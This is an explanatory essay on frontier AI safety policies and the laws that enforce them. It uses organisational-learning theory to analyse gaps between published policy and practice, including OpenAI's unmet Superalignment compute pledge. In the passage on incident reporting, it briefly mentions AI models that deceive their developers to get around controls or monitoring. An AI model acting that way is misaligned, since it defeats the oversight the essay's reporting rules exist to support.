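# Frontier AI safety policies as written and as practiced

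## Published safety policies and the laws that bind companies to them

A frontier safety policy is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe dangers, and what it will do if it finds them. Such dangers include a model helping a novice make a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks by itself. The industry calls the most advanced general-purpose models of the day "frontier" models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini. Companies began to publish these policies in 2023 as voluntary promises. Since January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to publish a policy and follow it. The European Union has its own rules, and New York's take effect in January 2027.

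### From test to decision

Most of the policies follow the same steps. The company tests a model and compares the result with a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which the policy requires stronger protection. If the model has crossed the threshold, the company applies a safeguard, such as a filter against misuse or tighter security. Then it decides whether to go ahead and publishes what it found.

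Suppose a developer adopts this rule: if a model can break into more than 5 of our 20 practice networks without human help, we will not release it until our misuse filter stops at least 95 of 100 attack requests. In testing, a new model breaks into seven networks, so the filter must meet that standard before release. The filter stops 90 of 100 attack requests, so the developer delays the launch. After two more weeks of work, it stops 97. An executive approves the release, and the company reports the results in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anyone who has both the rule and the card can check the reported results against the promise.

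Safety policies often define their thresholds in imprecise terms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits not to release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

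In a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI describes how it uses test scores and expert judgment to decide whether a model's assistance is "meaningful". It first runs tests with performance levels fixed in advance. A weak result can help to rule out that the model has reached the threshold, but a strong one does not prove that it has. Experts then investigate further, and the company makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. It says it has sometimes treated a model as having reached the threshold because it could not rule this out. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It reports that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, while Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds for their flexibility.

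The decision is internal. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the company's leadership then decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. The same leaders are responsible for the launch date.

All twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025 described safeguards for released models, but only nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI set conditions for halting a release but not for halting development, and Cohere set neither.

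### From METR's proposal to the current texts

METR proposed frontier safety policies in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy", and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September of that year. OpenAI published its framework later that year, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a protocol for evaluating its models for severe risks and for reducing those risks through information security, safeguards on release and accountability practices. No regulator had the power to enforce these commitments. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025 METR had found twelve published policies, so at most twelve of the twenty signatories had published one.

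Companies keep revising their safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, the ninth version since 2023 and the fifth that year. It now includes periodic risk reports, with provisions for outside reviewers, and an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors. OpenAI's latest published text is version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) traced most of its content to 2023. After early evidence that its Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for the safety evidence it wants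 to require before a certain kind of frontier training run continues.

METR's December 2025 list includes Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0), Meta's Frontier AI Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (which shares its name with OpenAI's newer document), Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, xAI's Risk Management Framework and NVIDIA's Frontier AI Risk Assessment. The remaining policies are from Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere.

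### California's duty to comply

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has made these policies legally binding on large frontier developers since 1 January 2026. Its central clause, in the copy held by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, requires each of them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer is "large" if it has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and took in over $500 million with its affiliates in the previous year.

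The legislature listed ten subjects that a framework must cover, including thresholds, safeguards, outside testers, the security of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and the risks of using a model inside the company. It did not set any thresholds itself. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each subject and then do what it described, so a vague framework is easier to obey than a precise one. If theAI developer changes its framework, it must follow the new version, and the act does not bar changes that weaken the framework. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

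A company that violates its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For the smallest company that counts as large, one penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, although several violations could add up. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Critics who believe a developer has broken its framework, as some already allege, can complain publicly or write to the Attorney General.

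The act also binds companies through their public statements. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. It can do this in a system card. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith, so a developer that skipped a step risks breaking the law if it reports having taken it.

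Outsiders will learn less from incident reports than they might expect. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, but theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, as are the summaries of risk from internal use that large developers submit, normally every three months. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised, aggregated report on incidents each year.

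Employees can also expose a broken promise. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate if they report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or a manager with authority over the matter. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that these employees, unlike outside critics, can go to court themselves.

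Whistleblower protection extends beyond the safety team. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, Miles Kodama and Michael Chen of METR (2026) note that an older California statute protects any employee in the state who reports a breach of the law. Breaking a published framework is now a breach of the law, so the statute covers an engineer with no safety duties who reports such a breach to the authorities with reasonable cause.

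### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act largely copies California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk uses the same words to summarise the central duty in both laws, which is to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. As in California, private parties have no right to sue. New York left out California's whistleblower protections but added a dedicated office within the Department of Financial Services to review risk assessments and incident reports. The department can write further rules, but the Attorney General remains responsible for prosecuting companies that break their frameworks.

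In the EU, the AI Act is the binding law, and the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI sets out steps a developer can take to comply with it. Signing the Code is voluntary. Kodama and Chen report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the companies that accepted its safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign and has to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means.

Signatories must also write standards for themselves and then meet them. For each systemic risk, they must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Each signatory also names the kinds of attacker it intends to keep out and must then implement security protections that meet this goal. The Code goes beyond the American laws by also holding companies to standards they did not write. California requires a developer to describe its approach to using outside evaluators, while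 the Code requires it to bring in qualified independent ones for a new frontier model, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. The Code recommends giving those who test a model before release at least twenty business days of access. The European Commission, which includes the European AI Office, is responsible for enforcement.

The three regimes also differ in whom they cover and in how fast a company must report an incident.

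| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | Code of Practice, EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 for signatories; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations or more, under the AI Act |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
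| Usual recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Source | AGORA | Davis Polk | Kodama and Chen |

### Two documents side by side

Anthropic and OpenAI each responded to these laws by writing a compliance framework to meet their legal duties, separate from their voluntary safety policies. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and sabotage or loss of control by AI systems. Anthropic said it would use this framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulation, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect what the company thinks best practice should be. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 and gave a similar reason for having two documents. OpenAI (2026)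 wrote that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices beyond current legal requirements.

The split has practical advantages, because a voluntary policy can use its own definition of catastrophe and cover models below the legal compute thresholds, and a company may be readier to promise more than the law demands if the extra promise carries no fine. But the split also affects which promises the law can enforce, as OpenAI's two documents show. The Frontier Governance Framework repeats the Preparedness Framework's description of a High biological model almost word for word as "Tier 2", and its description of a Critical one as "Tier 3", but attaches different consequences to them. The Preparedness Framework sets a specific requirement for each level, including safeguards during development for a Critical model. The newer Frontier Governance Framework has one general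 rule for all tiers, under which OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels unless further measures reduce it enough. The newer framework applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal ones only in some cases. It also covers harmful manipulation of people, a risk that the EU Code includes and the Preparedness Framework does not track, though OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory and has set no tiers.

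OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its frontier AI framework under California's SB 53. If that designation holds, violating only the Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy, would not violate the framework that SB 53 enforces. A prosecutor could argue that the Preparedness Framework also qualifies, because it fits the act's definition of a frontier AI framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and because OpenAI itself writes that the two documents together describe its practices. The act also bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk in general, so falsely claiming to have followed a voluntary policy could be unlawful even if failing to follow it was not.

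## Espoused theory and theory-in-use

When a model proves dangerous, a company's staff may depart from its published safety policy and follow an unwritten rule instead. Chris Argyris, who taught organizational behaviour at Yale and Harvard, and the philosopher Donald Schön developed terms for this difference in *Theory in Practice* (1974) and *Organizational Learning* (1978). People's espoused theory is the rule they give when asked how they would act, while their theory-in-use is the rule that governs what they do.

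In *Argyris and Schön's theory on congruence and learning*, Anderson retells a case from Argyris's research. A management consultant said that if he disagreed with a client, he would explain how he understood the disagreement and then agree with the client on what data could settle it. On a tape of such a conversation, he pushed his own view and dismissed the client's. Argyris and Schön thought that his conduct on the tape followed a theory of its own, rather than just departing from the one he had stated. He was keeping control of the problem, and someone who saw that could predict how he would treat his next client.

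### One launch decision, two rules

Argyris and Schön wrote both kinds of theory in the same form. The short version in the 1974 book, which Gall quotes, has a situation, a consequence that someone wants and an action. Argyris and Schön (1996), in *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?*, add the values that make the consequence seem desirable and the assumptions that make it plausible that the action will produce it. With the assumptions written in, the form is:

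In situation S, to achieve consequence C, under assumptions a₁ to aₙ, do A.

Suppose an AI developer's policy requires a full round of danger tests for any model "substantially more capable" than the last one tested, but does not define the phrase. A full round takes three weeks, and the company has announced a launch in eleven days. The new model scores nine points higher than the old one on a coding benchmark and about the same on a short biology quiz. At a planning meeting, the group decides that the new model is not substantially more capable, because the old model came closest to a threshold in biology and the biology scores have barely changed. The model launches on time, and the company writes in the system card that its policy did not require a full round.

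| | Espoused rule | Rule in use |
|---|---|---|
| Situation S | A new model is ready, and the policy does not make clear whether it needs a full round of tests | The same |
| Consequence C | Release the model on time, provided its severe risks are acceptable | The same |
| Assumption a₁ | The old model passed its full round | The same |
| Assumption a₂ | The new model is better at coding and about equal in biology | The same |
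| Assumption a₃ | A model may be dangerous until full tests show otherwise | A model is safe enough until something shows otherwise |
| Action A | Run the full round and move the launch | Read "substantially" narrowly and launch |

The difference lies in assumption a₃. Everyone at the meeting could share the goal and agree on the scores, yet when the wording left room for doubt, they resolved it in favour of release. Probably none of them would defend that assumption aloud, and if a colleague asked whether an untested model is safe by default, they would say no.

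A single meeting does not establish that this is the rule. The staff may sincerely believe that better coding has no bearing on biological danger, and might have skipped the tests even without a launch date. Argyris and Schön treat such alternatives as hypotheses to test against further observation. Here, that would mean observing what the staff do with a model that has similarly mixed scores but no launch date. If they run the full round of tests, the date probably explains their earlier choice. If they skip it again, the technical belief becomes a more likely explanation.

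### Why asking is not enough

Dick and Dalmau, in *Argyris and Schön*, compare finding a theory-in-use to working out the grammar of a language from the way people talk. Native speakers follow rules they cannot state, so a linguist proposes a rule, listens for sentences that do not fit it and tries again. According to Argyris and Schön, an organization's members are likewise unable to put some of what they know into words. They could say other things but do not, because saying them would expose a conflict with the official account and embarrass or threaten someone.

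Even people who are willing to explain their actions are unreliable sources. They forget what they were thinking or reconstruct it later to suit their present interests, and inside an organization, being asked why something went wrong can feel like a test of loyalty. Argyris and Schön therefore preferred recordings of meetings at which something was at stake, and expected questionnaires and interviews to yield mostly espoused theories. They took a similar view of policy statements and job descriptions, which often do not match what the organization does, so reading a safety policy more closely cannot show whether the company follows it.

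### What people protect under pressure

A theory-in-use also has governing variables, the things a person tries to keep within an acceptable range. Anderson gives the example of someone who wants to suppress conflict and appear competent. When an argument starts, this person says as little as possible, which serves both aims for the moment, although the quarrel is likely to return. At the invented developer, the governing variables might include the launch date, a reputation for caution, and peace between the product and safety teams. The narrow reading of "substantially" kept all of these in range, whereas a delay would have missed the launch date and an open violation would have damaged the reputation for caution.

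Argyris believed that people vary widely in the theories they espouse but hardly at all in the theory they act on when an issue is threatening. He called this common theory-in-use Model I. Its governing variables are achieving one's own purpose, winning and not losing, suppressing negative feelings, and being rational. People who follow it try to control the situation alone, treat their own judgments as obvious, and leave embarrassing facts unsaid. He found that most people espouse something close to Model II, whose governing variables are valid information, free and informed choice, and internal commitment to that choice. People who follow Model II still argue for their views, but they show their evidence and invite others to find fault with it.

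Argyris (1982), in *The Executive Mind and Double-Loop Learning*, describes an exercise in which he gave fifteen top officers of a five-billion-dollar corporation some sentences that a manager, Y, had said to X, an older colleague whose work had declined. The officers judged Y ineffective because they thought he was blunt, did not listen, and would only make X defensive. Argyris then had them write out how they would discuss this with Y. Five told Y their verdict more or less directly. The other ten began with leading questions, hoping that Y would discover his errors. Both groups judged Y and kept control of the conversation, which is what they had advised Y not to do to X, and they seemed not to notice. Argyris reports the same result from 27 groups totaling just under 1,000 people.

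### Correcting an error and questioning a goal

Argyris and Schön defined learning as the detection and correction of error. Their 1978 definitions, quoted in the infed article *Chris Argyris*, call learning single-loop when the correction lets an organization carry on with its present policies and objectives, and double-loop when it changes the underlying norms, policies and objectives. *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (Argyris, 1982) explains the difference with a thermostat set to 68 degrees. The thermostat performs single-loop learning when it turns on the heat in a cold room, but it would have to question the setting to perform double-loop learning.

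If critics complain about the launch and the developer responds by defining "substantially more capable" as ten points or more on a named benchmark, that is single-loop learning. It closes one loophole, but at the next launch the staff may find another vague phrase, perhaps "full round", and read it the same way. Double-loop learning would mean asking why staff keep resolving doubt in favour of the launch date, and then changing that priority. The company might give the decision to someone who is not responsible for meeting the date.

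Argyris saw a single-loop fix fall short at a large newspaper. Its top managers competed with one another, and most insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would reduce the rivalry. A year after the newspaper adopted both, some errors had disappeared, but the harder ones were now hidden inside the new system. The managers who had most opposed working on the rivalry admitted that the system had not reduced it.

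A change of values is not always an improvement. Argyris and Schön write that one has to judge the new values, and the inquiry that led to them, case by case. For example, an AI developer that reconsidered its priorities and stopped caring about safety would also have gone through double-loop learning.

### Defensive routines

Argyris used the term "defensive routines" for the habits that keep such questions from coming up. These routines protect people from embarrassment or threat, but in doing so keep them from finding out its causes. *Action science and organizational learning* (Argyris, 1995) describes how people create these routines for a whole organization without intending to. In one case Argyris recounts, managers at every level softened the wording of their reports, partly to avoid alarming their superiors and partly to protect themselves from blame. The error that these reports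 obscured cost millions of dollars and forced the organization to close major facilities. Lower-level managers had known about it for several years.

If people cannot discuss a topic, they usually cannot discuss that fact either. At a large professional firm, the top executives had agreed to be candid about mediocre work. When they examined written scenarios of their own conversations, they found that about half of them approached the subject indirectly while denying that they did so. One executive reasoned that subordinates must have noticed, yet nobody ever mentioned it. He concluded that the executives must have been teaching people which subjects to avoid and how to hide that they were avoiding them.

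The minutes of the AI developer's planning meeting might read "scope of testing agreed". A tester who said that the group chose its narrow reading of the policy because of the launch date would be accusing colleagues of putting the launch before safety. Adding that nobody was allowed to mention the date would also accuse them of a cover-up. So the tester keeps quiet, and a new colleague who reads the minutes a year later mistakes the narrow reading for a technical finding. Argyris and Schön argue in *Organizational Learning* that games of camouflage and deception would largely inhibit members who tried to diagnose such a system themselves, because the diagnosis breaks the system's rules.

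### Other explanations of a gap

Staff whose theory-in-use departs from the policy may sincerely believe that they follow it, whereas a liar knows which rule he acts on and states a different one to deceive. Outsiders often cannot tell the two cases apart, and the best evidence of a lie would be private messages in which people acknowledge that their practice differs from the policy. The distinction matters legally because California's SB 53 has a good-faith exception.

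A company may also break a sincere promise because it lacks the laboratory, qualified testers or computing power to keep it. More resources should then allow it to keep the promise. This explanation becomes less convincing if the shortage recurs while the company spends freely on other things, since Argyris and Schön count how an organization allocates resources as part of its theory-in-use.

Some gaps between policy and practice persist because they are useful to the organization. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in a 1977 article that organizations adopt the formal structures others expect, such as a safety office or a written procedure, to appear legitimate. The organizations then keep those structures from affecting everyday work by avoiding close inspection. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. If decoupling explained an AI developer's conduct, one would expect its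 engineers to plan launches without opening the safety policy. The staff in the invented case opened it and argued over a word, so the policy had at least some influence on them.

Diane Vaughan, also a sociologist, found a slower process behind the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers repeatedly discovered damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time, they analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and saw the next shuttle return safely. Eventually they came to treat damage that the design had not allowed for as normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, and she stressed that the people involved were largely following NASA's procedures. One hurried meeting at an AI developer does not amount to normalization of deviance, but the developer might have reached that point if nobody asks by the fourth model whether "substantially" applies.

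Meyer and Rowan's decoupling and Vaughan's normalization are compatible with Argyris and Schön's account. A theory-in-use is the rule people follow, and the other two concepts may explain why it came to differ from the official rule.

### Breach, disputed reading and rewriting

A company's conduct can differ from its written commitment in several ways, whatever the cause. The cybersecurity rule imagined earlier can illustrate them. Under that rule, a company may not release a dangerous model until its filter stops at least 95 of 100 attack requests.

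A breach is conduct that contradicts every reasonable reading of a commitment. For example, the filter stops 90 requests, and the company releases the model to everyone anyway. Conduct can be a breach regardless of motive, even if it was an honest mistake.

A disputed reading is conduct that fits the company's interpretation of the commitment but not its critics'. For example, with the filter still at 90, the company gives the model to two thousand paying customers as a "preview" and maintains that a preview is not a release. The decision about "substantially more capable" is another example.

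Rewriting means changing a commitment so that it allows conduct that would have violated the old text. If the company lowers the requirement from 95 to 90 on Monday and releases the model on Tuesday, it has complied with the policy in force at release.

Rewriting is the hardest of these to judge. *Chris Argyris* reports his view that people become more effective as their espoused theory and theory-in-use come to agree, but a company can produce agreement by improving its conduct or by lowering its promise. New evidence may justify a lower number. Perhaps the ten requests that got past the filter were only for information found in textbooks. The timing of the change and the company's stated reasons help to distinguish a correction from an excuse. It also helps to know whether the company ever revises a rule in a way that makes it give up a launch.

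### Objections to the theory

When Argyris and Schön first spoke of organizational learning in the early 1970s, some distinguished social scientists objected. They felt that only people learn and think, and that saying the same of an organization turned it into a mystical super-person. Argyris and Schön answer with the example of a crowd of students protesting against their university's financial aid policy. The crowd cannot decide anything in its own name. It becomes an organization as its members agree on ways of making decisions for the group, authorize some people to act for it and settle who belongs. Individuals still do all the acting, but some of their acts now count as the group's, and the pattern in those acts is the organization's theory-in-use. That pattern can outlast the members, as in the US Army, which replaces all its personnel over fifty years or so while its ways of commanding,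 promoting and training may stay much the same.

An AI developer easily meets these conditions, since it has executives with authority over releases. But Argyris and Schön acknowledge that the departments of a large organization can have their own theories-in-use. A safety team may treat doubt as a reason to test, while a product team treats it as a reason to proceed. Someone who watched only the safety team could therefore get the company's rule for releases wrong. To learn that rule, an observer has to look at the decisions of the people who can approve or stop a release.

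Argyris reports finding the same theory-in-use, Model I, among rich and poor, men and women, and in several cultures. But Anderson knew of no studies by anyone else that had tested Argyris's predictions, and *Chris Argyris* attributes the vast bulk of the research to Argyris and his associates. *Descriptive and normative research on organizational learning*, a 2001 review of Argyris and Schön's contribution, treats some aspects of the work as controversial. Much of the data consists of conversations that people wrote down for a seminar, and Argyris and Schön do not claim that anyone spoke those words. This is weak support for a claim about nearly everyone, and even weaker support for a claim about how companies release products. The distinction between professed and practised rules needs much less evidence, because it requires only that the two sometimes differ, and the tape of the consultant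 shows that they do.

The theory may be impossible to disprove. Argyris held that a theory lies behind all behaviour, but one can invent such a theory for any act after the fact. He also told readers that, if he was right, they could write only dialogue consistent with their theory-in-use. Denials raise a similar problem. Dick and Dalmau recount a leadership workshop at which school principals nearly rioted when they heard that their conduct seemed to serve aims such as winning. Dick and Dalmau took the reaction as an illustration of the theory, but the principals would also have been angry if the workshop's leaders had misjudged them.

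Argyris and Schön reply that they make predictions in advance and try to prove them false. They scored transcripts, checked that different observers scored them alike, and predicted how particular ways of judging other people would affect a discussion and the relations between departments. Argyris also asked readers to mail him their answers to the X and Y exercise if they differed from his sample's. Such tests can check a particular theory-in-use, though not the general claim that some theory lies behind every act. Before the AI developer's next launch, an observer could write down the rule that its staff will settle any unclear term in favour of release whenever a full round of tests would delay the date. If the staff then postpone the launch to run the tests, the observer has to narrow the rule or give it up.

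## Compute promised to safety work and compute delivered

Outsiders can rarely sit in on launch meetings, but decisions about computing power leave records. AI developers train, test and run their models on specialised chips called graphics processing units (GPUs), and call the chips' processing power "compute". Compute is a good place to look for a company's theory-in-use. Managers can divide it into almost any fraction, so they seldom have to give a team all of it or none. The software that assigns jobs to chips can also record what ran and for how long. OpenAI introduced a system called Control Room on its *Safety* news page in November 2026 as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

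Compute is also scarce, so giving more to one team leaves less for others. In Kim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said that the company had been short of compute for many years and that its most intense internal conversations were about who gets it. More spending has not ended the shortage. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's computing resources, Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. At that level of spending, a promise of 20% could cost about $10 billion.

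### How a team gets compute

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, a Fortune investigation, Kahn (2024) described how OpenAI's researchers obtained compute at the time. The company set a compute budget for each team and reassessed it every quarter. A team that needed more between budget meetings, perhaps for a new project, could request extra "flex" compute, but senior executives could refuse the request.

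By late 2025 the reviews had become more frequent. In Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that he and a colleague reviewed and ranked about 300 projects every one to two months. He said that staff were "very creative" in trying to make backroom deals for GPUs, and that the hardest part was telling people that the company could not fund their project at the moment. He wanted the company's roughly 500 researchers to know its priorities, which he said OpenAI communicated in words and through its compute allocations.

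Chen's account supports treating allocation as evidence of priorities, but one refusal proves little, because when 300 projects compete for the same chips, some good proposals will lose, including some about safety. A refusal is more informative when the company has publicly promised a certain amount of compute to the work it is refusing, as OpenAI did in 2023.

### The Superalignment pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said that OpenAI had no way to steer such a system or prevent it from "going rogue", that the result could be human extinction, and that the system might arrive within the decade. The company gave itself four years to solve the problem. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike, who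 had been head of alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as people intend).

OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use "vast amounts of compute" to run that research at scale. It therefore promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date" on alignment over the following four years. Leike tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported.

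The words "to date" limited the promise to compute OpenAI had already secured by July 2023, but they were easy to miss. The South China Morning Post left them out and reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a fifth of all its compute.

### What the team received

The team lasted about ten months. In November 2023 Sutskever, then on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled and Altman returned. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. He formally left the company in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other parts of the company.

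Leike explained himself in posts on X. He wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for several months and had sometimes struggled for compute. A few days later Kahn published the accounts of half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They all said the team had never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. They also said executives routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor the company responded to Fortune's requests for comment.

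Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, but Leike and William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, gave similar accounts under their own names. Saunders, who was testifying in favour of regulation, told a Senate committee that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed" (Saunders, 2024).

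According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported two years later, in April 2026, that the team had received only around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. An old GPU does less work in an hour than a new one, so a share measured in chips or GPU hours overstates how much computing the team could do.

The company refused requests from the team for more compute, and one of Kahn's sources said the shortage held up the team's more ambitious ideas. The refusals are evidence against the innocent explanation for part of the shortfall, which is that a new team of 25 people might have been unable to use a fifth of a large company's compute in its first year. The team did publish experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one.

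Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said that it grew worse after November 2023, by which time the team had lost Sutskever, the only member with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for its compute. Another said that the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, the team's supply depended partly on Sutskever's influence, so executives were not treating the 20% as a fixed obligation even while he was there. The other source's account makes his departure less important and suggests that safety research had ranked low all along. Both accounts are consistent with a practice of making the team compete for compute each quarter like any other team, despite OpenAI's public promise.

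### Three readings of 20%

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what the promise required, which OpenAI never told the team. One of Kahn's sources said there was no clear metric for calculating the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the commitment in the fourth.

A simplified calculation shows the size of the difference. If one unit is the work that OpenAI's July 2023 chips can do in a year, and the company's capacity doubles annually, it has 1, 2, 4 and 8 units over four years, or 15 in total.

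On Reading A, OpenAI sets aside a fifth of the 2023 chips for the whole period. Alignment research gets 0.2 units a year and 0.8 in total, or 5.3% of the company's compute over the four years. On Reading B, the 20% is a single amount spread over the period, so research gets 0.05 units a year and 0.2 in total, or 1.3%. On Reading C, which leaves out "to date", as the South China Morning Post did, research gets a fifth of all capacity, old and new. That comes to 3 units, fifteen times as much as on Reading B.

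OpenAI's capacity grew faster than this. Epoch AI estimates that it roughly tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. If capacity triples every year, the four-year total is 40 units, and the two readings tied to the 2023 stock each come to a smaller share of it.

| | Required in year one, as a share of the 2023 stock | Four-year share if capacity doubles yearly | Four-year share if capacity triples yearly |
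|---|---|---|---|
| Reading A: 20% of the 2023 stock every year | 20% | 5.3% | 2% |
| Reading B: 5% of the 2023 stock every year | 5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Reading C: 20% of all capacity | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The text fits A or B better than C, which requires ignoring two of its words. Even B requires 5% in the first year, and the reported 1% to 2% is well below that. The shortfall does not depend much on which total the percentage refers to. If it was a share of OpenAI's current capacity, and that capacity grew at a steady rate that would triple it in a year, 2% would average about 3.3% of the 2023 stock over the team's ten months, still below 5%.

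So low a figure is compatible only with the last possibility Kahn's source mentioned, that most of the compute would come in the fourth year. That schedule would also require only a small share of OpenAI's capacity. Giving alignment research nothing for three years and all 0.2 units in the fourth would take 2.5% of that year's capacity if capacity had doubled annually, and 0.7% if it had tripled. Nobody could then show before July 2027 that OpenAI had broken the promise. Yet a company that believed it had four years to solve the problem would have little reason to save nearly all the compute for the last one, and the executives apparently never told the team that more was coming.

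### Whose work counted

In July 2024 a group of US senators wrote to OpenAI about the pledge. In the letter, published by Senator Schatz's office, they asked what steps the company was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research or, if it was not, what the actual percentage was. OpenAI did not give a percentage but replied that it continued to uphold the commitment, which it said had always covered safety efforts across the company and not just one team. On 1 August Altman posted, as reproduced by NDTV, that OpenAI would give "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts" throughout the company, "as we said last july".

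Critics answered that everyone had understood the compute to be for the Superalignment team, and one called the new account gaslighting. The 2023 text gives OpenAI some support on this narrow point. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet", but it promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. If other teams were doing enough of that work, the Superalignment team's 1% or 2% would not by itself show that OpenAI had broken its promise.

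Altman's change from "superintelligence alignment" to "safety efforts" is harder to defend. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that the new team's work was "in addition to" its existing work on making current models such as ChatGPT safer and on preventing misuse. A filter that stops ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice is a safety effort, but it belongs to the existing work that OpenAI had separated from the new team's. The dispute over the team's low share is about how to read the original promise, whereas Altman's version comes closer to changing the promise while presenting it as a restatement. He also dropped "secured to date". Taken literally, that expands the promise to a fifth of all computing resources, a much larger amount, although nothing suggests that he meant to raise it.

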